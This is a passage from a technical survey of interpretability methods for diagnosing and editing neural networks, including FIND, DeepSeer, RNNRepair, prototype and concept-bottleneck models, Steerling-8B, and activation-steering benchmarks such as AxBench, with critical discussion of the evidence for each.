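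On abusive comments, the same procedure made the gender bias worse, which only a separate measurement of bias could reveal. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably judged these features relevant to abuse, so they stayed in the network. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, 18 out of 30 on average. This reduced the bias on three of the four measures, but lowered the F1 score by 4% on the original data and 1% on a second data set.

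The method is less suited to recurrent networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues got less promising results with bidirectional LSTMs, and suspect that the word clouds misrepresented the units. The mask probably also works less well in LSTMs. In their convolutional networks, a feature feeds only the output layer, so cutting that connection removes it. A hidden unit in an LSTM also feeds the gates at the next step, so it can still influence the output through the other units.

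### Diagnosing a recurrent network with a state diagram

DeepSeer was designed for recurrent networks. It clusters the hidden states from the training texts into 40 states and draws them as a diagram, with arrows for transitions. The size of a node shows how many texts pass through it, its colour shows which label is more common there, and clicking it lists the words that lead to it. One node in Alice's network is associated with words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the label there was toxic 39,948 times and harmless 5,046 times. A separate list contains sequences of states that occur only in misclassified texts. For Alice, these include sequences corresponding to "!!!" and "???".

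The diagram is a surrogate, so its value depends on how closely it follows the network. On test data, it gave the same label as the network for 99.9% of comments (toxic or harmless), 97.0% of Quora questions (sincere or insincere) and 85.6% of news articles (four topics). A surrogate that always answered "harmless" would probably match the network on about 90% of the comments.

The word-by-word labels avoid this problem because they come from the network's own output layer. But if that layer was trained only on the hidden state at the end of each text, its labels for earlier words may be less reliable.

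Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeer with LIME in a study of 28 graduate students, half of whom used each tool. The students had 30 minutes to explore a network trained on either the Quora questions or the news articles, then 10 minutes to explain five wrong predictions.

| | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors, per person | 4.3 | 1.9 |
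| Words correctly blamed for an error, per person | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |

DeepSeer users also noticed patterns over time. One saw that "football" correctly moved the network towards sports, but "UK" then moved it to world news, where it stayed. LIME can't show this because it gives each word a single weight.

The comparison favours DeepSeer in two ways. LIME explains single predictions, but the first task was about the network as a whole. Also, two of the researchers decided what had caused the five errors by inspecting the hidden states and training data. DeepSeer shows both, but the LIME group could see only the data. A comparison with LSTMVis or RNNVis would have been fairer, but the team couldn't get either tool to run on its networks because both depend on outdated software.

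The participants also proposed improvements to the network. Five DeepSeer users and two LIME users noticed that it forgot earlier words and suggested adding attention. The researchers counted a suggestion as useful if it addressed a cause of the errors and was an accepted technique in machine learning. Nobody implemented the suggestions, so the study shows that people diagnosed errors better with DeepSeer, but not that they could repair the network. The RNNVis team did act on a diagnosis once, by balancing its review data and retraining, but its members had built both the tool and the network.

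### From clustered states to retraining

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *RNNRepair*, automate the step from diagnosis to retraining. They also cluster the hidden states, then record which training texts led the network to read a given word $x$ in a given state $q$:

$$I(q, x) = \{\text{training texts in which the network reads } x \text{ in state } q\}$$

RNNRepair treats a word in a misclassified text as a likely cause of the error if this set has fewer than five members for that word. One network wrongly labelled "Just noticed who gave that lulz" as negative. The sets for the first five words contain 43, 11, 19, 5 and 89 texts, but the set for "lulz" is empty, and the predicted label turns negative at that word. To repair the network, RNNRepair inserts the word into training texts with the correct label, at points where the network is in the same state, and retrains the network. The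 method assumes that the extra word doesn't change what the label should be.

The table shows the percentage of selected errors that this repaired, compared with inserting the word into randomly chosen texts:

| Training texts used | Toxic comments, RNNRepair | Toxic comments, random | Film reviews, RNNRepair | Film reviews, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| 15 | 66% | 63% | 52% | 22% |
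| 25 | 73% | 66% | 61% | 48% |
| 45 | 82% | 61% | 65% | 61% |

RNNRepair did better in every row, but often not by much. A good part of the repair seems to come from showing the network the word in correctly labeled texts, regardless of the network's state.

The advantage was larger for an LSTM that read images of handwritten digits row by row. Xie and colleagues collected 23 images that several trained networks had all misclassified. For each, they looked for training images of the correct digit that took the network through a similar sequence of states, and made rotated or shifted copies of them. Adding 161 of these copies repaired 50.9% of the errors on average. Randomly chosen copies repaired 18.7%, and retraining on the original data repaired 5.7%.

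The same records can help with relabelling. When the researchers gave 30% of the images of the digit 7 the label 1, RNNRepair was good at finding the wrong labels that caused errors. After a one-time 76 seconds to build the clusters, it took 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds for an established method that uses gradients.

All these repair rates count only the inputs that had failed, so they don't show what happened to texts the network had classified correctly. One of the toxic-comment errors came from the word "heck" in a harmless question. After training on dozens of harmless comments containing "heck", the network might also classify an insult containing the word as harmless. Measuring accuracy on all other test texts before and after the repair would show whether this happens.

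The word-level repair also doesn't cover Alice's type of error. It handles cases where one word makes a network classify a harmless text as negative, whereas her network missed an insult. Xie and colleagues left such errors for future work because they usually found no single word responsible.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Alice and RNNRepair both start from a known error. A network can also rely on a misleading signal that works just as well on the test data, so no error reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such signals in image networks, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

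They added a signal to all training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of young children's hands. The other signals were stripes and a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the signal to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

When an image contained the tag, importance maps from the faulty network usually highlighted it. The maps did much worse with the blurred background. Maps from sound networks often highlighted the tag too, giving false alarms. These maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to a map showing only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. If an analyst looked only at images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

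The team then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a network that recognises dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of the groups received a warning about possible misleading signals. The table gives median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
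| Scores for concepts that the user defines | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group with concept scores clearly rejected the faulty network, and only when warned. Concept scores also require someone to name the suspicious concept in advance. Importance maps lowered the rating from 4 to 3, but a difference of one point may be noise, since people who received a warning and no explanation rated the faulty network above the sound one.

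*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own results apply to time series. Text could be easier in one respect, because a misleading word is visible once someone looks at it. The crowd workers who used FIND disabled features that responded to people's names, though nobody had warned them about names. They looked at every feature, however, which is practical with 30 but much harder with thousands.

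### Judging explanations by what they make possible

In their May 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations partly by the decisions they lead to. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions with some goal beyond interpretability itself. They assess actionability by concreteness, which is how precisely the work describes an action, and validation, which is how much evidence shows that the action helps.

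The suggestions from the DeepSeer study are fairly concrete but unvalidated. "Add attention" is clear, for example, but nobody tested it on the network in question. FIND and RNNRepair are more concrete and better validated because both made the changes and measured the results, although RNNRepair did not measure side effects.

Orgad and colleagues support their view that much research falls short with several findings:

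- At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable for 21.8% of the submissions.
- An analysis of citations found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and rarely credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.
- In a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often beat methods based on interpretability.

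The first figure is only a rough guide because it comes from reviewers' opinions at one workshop. The benchmark is stronger evidence because it compares results with simpler alternatives.

Orgad and colleagues also list successes. In robot learning, researchers who measured the influence of each training demonstration got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the data. Interpretability researchers had found that transformers contain attention heads that continue repeated patterns, and Orgad and colleagues say this finding directly influenced how Mamba selects what to keep in its state.

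One objection to demanding applications is that nobody can predict which basic research will become useful, so the demand could stop valuable work. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory research matters, and want usefulness to be one criterion among others. Some safety researchers object that safety is the only application worth pursuing, since the same insights could also make models more powerful. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that covers both safety and performance, but this doesn't remove the risk of making models more powerful.

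The hardest objection is that simpler methods may work just as well. Some researchers concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and they recommend comparing it with ordinary methods such as fine-tuning. In FIND, ten workers judged each of 30 word clouds, giving 300 answers per network. The experiments compared each network with its earlier version, but not with one that had received 300 additional labels instead, a comparison that would help test the objection.

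## Changing behaviour through prototypes, concepts and hidden-state edits

Some researchers build editable parts, in the form of stored examples or named concepts, into the network before training. Others edit the activations of an already trained network.

### Prototypes that a user can replace

In ProSeNet, the network that Ming and Qu designed with a built-in explanation, the stored examples are vectors called prototypes. An LSTM or another recurrent encoder reads the sequence, and its last hidden state becomes a vector $e$. The network compares $e$ with each stored prototype vector $p_i$ and turns the similarities into a score for each class:

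$$a_i = \exp\big(-\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2\big), \qquad z = W a$$

The similarity $a_i$ is 1 if the two vectors are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The matrix $W$ holds each prototype's weight for each class, and a softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities. Training keeps the weights at or above zero, so similarity to a prototype can never lower a class's score.

For the pizza review, ProSeNet's explanation lists two prototypes. "Good food but worst service" has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 for the negative class, so it contributes 1.45. "Service is really slow" has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1, so it adds 0.33. If no other prototype contributed, the total of 1.78 would give the negative label a probability of about 86%. The first prototype represents the whole pattern of praise followed by complaint, so the explanation doesn't need a separate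 score for the word "but".

A prototype vector can't be read unless it is tied to a text, so during training ProSeNet regularly replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training sequence. It then tries removing words one at a time and keeps the shortened version whose vector is closest to the prototype. On restaurant reviews, this cut the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words with no significant change in accuracy. A penalty pushes apart prototypes that are too similar, since near-duplicates would clutter the explanation.

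The design costs little accuracy:

| Task | ProSeNet | Ordinary LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, positive or negative | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Restaurant reviews, one to five stars | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Proteins, 100 families | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Heartbeats, five types | 97.7% | 98.0% |

On heartbeats, ProSeNet's accuracy was similar to the LSTM's, but its average precision over the five types was lower (85.0% against 90.0%) and its average recall was higher (92.6% against 89.3%). It missed fewer beats of the rarer types but raised more false alarms. The reviews had fewer than 25 words each, and a prototype taken from a long document would be much harder to read at a glance.

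A user can create, revise or delete a prototype. Fine-tuning on the training data then adjusts the encoder and the voting weights to the user's changes. The prototype texts stay fixed, and the network recalculates their vectors as the encoder changes.

### What the ProSeNet steering test measured

Ming and Qu tested these edits on a review classifier with 80 prototypes that had non-negligible weights. Crowd workers answered 70 questions, each showing a review and three prototypes, including the one the network scored as most similar to the review. Workers picked the prototype with the most similar sentiment or "none of the above", and their most common choice counted as correct.

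The researchers then looked at every question the network had got wrong. If the reviews closest to the chosen prototype had mixed sentiment, they removed the prototype. If those reviews agreed but the prototype was a poor example of them, they replaced it with a better one. They revised 13 prototypes, removed 5 and fine-tuned the network. In a second round with crowd workers, the network's agreement with the majority choice rose from 61.8% to 68.2%, and its accuracy on test reviews rose by 0.1 percentage points.

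The gain in agreement is limited evidence that the edits helped. The percentages leave out questions where most people chose "none of the above", so they cover about 61 questions, and a gain of 6.4 points is about four questions. Individual workers also agreed with the majority more often in the second round (69.8% against 66.7%), so the questions may have become easier. The researchers made the edits using their own judgement of sentiment, so the test doesn't show how well a restaurant owner or a mechanic would make them.

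At best, the edits gave the network better explanations at the same accuracy. Nobody in the test tried to change a specific behaviour and checked the result. A user who wants reviews of slow-cooked lamb to count as positive could create the prototype "slow cooked lamb was wonderful". But the encoder determines which reviews are close to that prototype, and fine-tuning sets the prototype's weight in the prediction from the training data. If that data contains few reviews of slow-cooked lamb, the encoder may still place a new one close to "service is really slow".

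Deleting a prototype has a more predictable effect, at least until the model is fine-tuned. Removing "service is really slow" lowers the pizza review's negative score from 1.78 to 1.45 and leaves its label unchanged. Fine-tuning can then raise the weight of a similar prototype and restore much of the lost score. It also changes the vectors of all other reviews, which can correct some predictions and make others wrong without changing overall accuracy.

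### Correcting a named concept

A concept bottleneck gives the user a value to correct instead of an example to replace. The network first computes a list of concepts that people have named, then predicts the label from that list alone:

$$x \;\to\; c \;\to\; y$$

Suppose a review classifier has the concepts "good food", with a weight of +2, and "slow service", with a weight of −3. Given a positive review of slow-cooked lamb, it sets both concepts to 0.9. The score is 1.8 − 2.7 = −0.9, so the label is negative. A user who sees the concept values can set "slow service" to 0, which raises the score to +1.8 and makes the label positive.

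The correction needs no retraining and its effect is exact, but it applies only to this review. The part of the network that computes "slow service" hasn't changed, so it will make the same mistake in the next review that mentions lamb. Fixing that would take further training with labelled examples.

Such a network needs training data labelled with concepts, which somebody has to choose. It can also suffer from concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. For example, the value for "slow service" might also encode that the restaurant is expensive, if that helps predict the label. Setting the value to 0 would then delete both pieces of information.

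### A language model with built-in concepts

Until recently, concept bottlenecks were mostly limited to small classifiers, because nobody had concept labels for the trillions of words used to train language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs built a system to produce these labels. It extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and labelled passages containing more than a trillion tokens. The team then trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens rather than adding one token at a time.

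Just before the output layer, the model divides its residual-stream vector $r$ into three parts:

$$r = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the known concepts, each with a learned direction $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers unknown concepts, about three times as many, which the model learns without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts don't capture. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

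The parts add up to $r$ exactly because the remainder is defined as the difference, so they would do so even if the concepts were useless. The model can use the remainder to bypass the concepts, which a strict concept bottleneck doesn't allow. Training discourages this by randomly dropping parts of the remainder. In the finished base model, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, including the unknown concepts, which nobody has named. Removing the whole remainder made the model noticeably less capable in trials, so the team kept it.

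Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module adds a small overhead that stays the same at every scale. In their fits, loss falls slightly faster with the module as computing power increases, but they attribute this partly to the large concept list, which hurts the smallest models most. At 8 billion parameters, the module makes up about 4% of the model.

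Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6% and five similar models averaged 45.4%. These comparisons can't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts and how much from less training. Comparing Steerling with a twin model trained on the same data and computation, but without the concept module, would isolate the effect of the concepts. The team trained such pairs only at small sizes.

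### Built-in directions also needed training

To steer Steerling towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's direction to the residual stream at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards:

$$r \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c \rVert}$$

The team sets the strength $\gamma$ separately for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. Steering away from academic publishing by only subtracting its direction made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because their output weights point the opposite way. When steering away from a concept, the team therefore also lowers the scores of tokens that match it and leaves all other tokens' scores unchanged.

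A model that computes with named directions ought to respond when someone adds one. After the main training run, it often didn't. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, and where steering worked, the text got worse. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the model had never met an added direction in training and so had no way to handle one. They then gave it four short training phases in which they added concept directions and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing matching words. The table shows a language model's ratings from 0 to 2 for 72 random concepts, with the harmonic mean as the combined score:

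| | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Direction added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Direction added, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The further training also included 150 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the steering phases. A smaller experiment did isolate it, and the phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 with little effect on five ordinary benchmarks. But the trained model only about equalled the score that prompting had reached before the extra training. The comparison doesn't include the prompted version of the later model, which might well be better.

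### Steering an ordinary language model

Most language models have no built-in concept directions, so an engineer has to estimate them. The simplest method, difference in means, collects the model's activations $h$ on texts that contain a concept and on texts that don't, and subtracts the averages:

$$w = \text{mean}(h^{+}) - \text{mean}(h^{-}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

The engineer then adds $w$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, while the model generates text. The model's weights don't change, and setting $\alpha$ to zero undoes the edit. Other methods take $w$ from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. Early versions of the same idea include holding the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 and Wang and Reid's use of lens directions to edit Mamba's recurrent state.

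*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with simpler ones on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts, the model answered ordinary requests while a method pushed it to bring in the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them, such as one that brought in the concept but ignored the request, scored 0. *AxBench* used half of the requests to choose the strength of the push and the other half to measure the result.

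They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance of ranking a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains small edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
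| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The last row is the most instructive for anyone who wants to use an explanation to control a model, because the probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, steered much better because it is trained for both detection and steering.

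Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's average score fell slightly. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the request.

### Newer results on steering

Several papers from 2026 revise part of this ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels had lowered the sparse autoencoders' scores. The descriptions in AxBench were generated automatically and often referred to single words. They instead matched features with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering then came close to the LoRA score, though prompting was still better.

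Jørgensen and Hansen's method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site, whereas AxBench draws its concepts at random. The result therefore shows that some features are good controls and that their labels correctly describe their effects, but not that a user can find a feature for any concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

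*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation edits to imitate the effect of a prompt. These edits beat both prompting and LoRA on the two parts of AxBench that it reports, one for each Gemma model. They improved on prompting by expressing the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) found prompting still ahead on AxBench, but its own method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion on all three models it used.

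The best method therefore depends on what the user wants to change. Users can simply prompt a model to mention a topic, and language models are heavily trained to follow requests. Telling a model to be truthful may help less, because the model has to work out what that requires in each case. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench on related grounds. AxBench's concepts come from sparse-autoencoder features and are often very narrow, and its requests are a general sample not designed to test those concepts.

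### Scaling a bottleneck in Mamba

Activation steering can also aim at better performance in general instead of a particular concept. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for places in Mamba where too much information passes through too few components. They worked mainly with a 24-layer model of 130 million parameters and proceeded in three steps:

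1. To find the layer, they split the model's weights into simpler components and measured how widely each layer spreads its use of them. This measure, an entropy, jumped to 1.19 at layer 20, compared with 1.04 on average in the first 19 layers and 0.92 in the layer after it.
2. Within layer 20, they looked for directions of activity, which they call subspaces, that vary strongly as the model updates its recurrent state. They then set each one to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.
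3. They multiplied the activity of the important subspaces by 5 and of the neutral ones by 2. A search over factors from 0.1 to 100 on general text had picked these values.

Nothing needs retraining, and the same factors apply to every task. Across seven models and six benchmarks, Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27%. On two sets of long-context tests, the gains shrank as Mamba got larger:

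| Model size | RULER, before | RULER, after | Long Range Arena, before | Long Range Arena, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 72.6% | 78.3% | 52.0% | 60.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 84.2% | 86.2% | 56.1% | 63.6% |
| 2.8 billion | 85.1% | 86.8% | 65.6% | 67.5% |

The explanation for these gains is less well supported than the gains themselves. Of the layer's 768 subspaces, 668 passed the test in the second step, and the method amplifies 590 of them, over three quarters of the layer and too many to count as a small set of critical channels. The results for the instruction-following benchmark IFEval also conflict. The paper's text reports a gain of 17.5% for the smallest model, but its comparison of layers gives the same accuracy, 72.5%, with steering at layer 20 as without steering. Scaling any of the four neighbouring layers lowered accuracy to between 59% and 69%, so by those figures the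 analysis found the layer where amplification does the least harm.

As a further check, Mohan and colleagues redesigned Mamba to avoid the bottleneck and trained the new version from scratch. At 130 million parameters, it scored 81.7% on RULER and 68.0% on Long Range Arena, better than the scaled model. But they didn't test their seven changes separately, so the improvement could have come from changes unrelated to layer 20.

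### Finding a place and changing it

The Mamba study assumes that the best place to intervene is where an analysis finds a problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption for facts in transformers. Causal tracing, a common way to locate a fact, scrambles the model's input and then restores the original activations one place at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers conclude that the layer helps store the fact. Hase and colleagues then rewrote facts by editing the weights of different layers.

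The tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result for that layer did. Tracing shows where information is enough to restore an answer, while an edit only has to override that answer somewhere before the output.

Locating is still useful as a starting point for an engineer, but an edit needs its own evidence. For Mamba, that means comparing an edit at the chosen layer with edits at other layers and with no edit. On IFEval, the results were about the same.

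### Who can make the edit, and what else it changes

The approaches differ most in what they ask of the user:

| Approach | Who can make the edit | What needs training | How researchers checked for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Someone who knows the subject, with help for fine-tuning | The whole network, then fine-tuning after each edit | Overall test accuracy |
| Concept bottleneck, correcting a value | Someone who knows the subject | The whole network, with concept labels, but nothing after an edit | The edit affects only one prediction |
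| Steerling's concepts | Anyone who can run the model and pick from its concept list | The whole model, including practice with added directions | Ratings of text quality |
| Activation steering | An engineer with access to the activations | A direction for each concept | Ratings of fluency and relevance |
| Scaling Mamba's activations | An engineer with access to the activations | Nothing, but the layer and factors need a search | Scores on general benchmarks |
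| Prompting | Anyone | Nothing | Ratings of fluency and relevance |

The approaches built into a network come closest to serving the end users whom Strobelt and colleagues left for future work, but a developer has to train the right kind of network first, so they don't help with an LSTM that a hospital already runs. For a model already in use, activation steering needs an engineer, and prompting works only if the model follows instructions, which a recurrent classifier doesn't.

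The last column is the weakest part of this work. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which proposes a broader set of tests, points out that AxBench tests for unintended effects only by measuring fluency and instruction following. A steered model could pass both tests and still give wrong facts or comply with harmful requests. Other studies the paper cites found less coherent text, trade-offs between the intended behaviour and general ability, and effects that varied between prompts.

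A check can also be much more specific than a benchmark. For the lamb complaint, it would need happy reviews of slow-cooked dishes, whose labels should change, and complaints about slow service, whose labels should not. It would also need reviews that mention neither, to catch unexpected changes. A user can write the first two sets without knowing anything about the network, and the same reviews could be used to test a replaced prototype, an added direction or a retrained LSTM.
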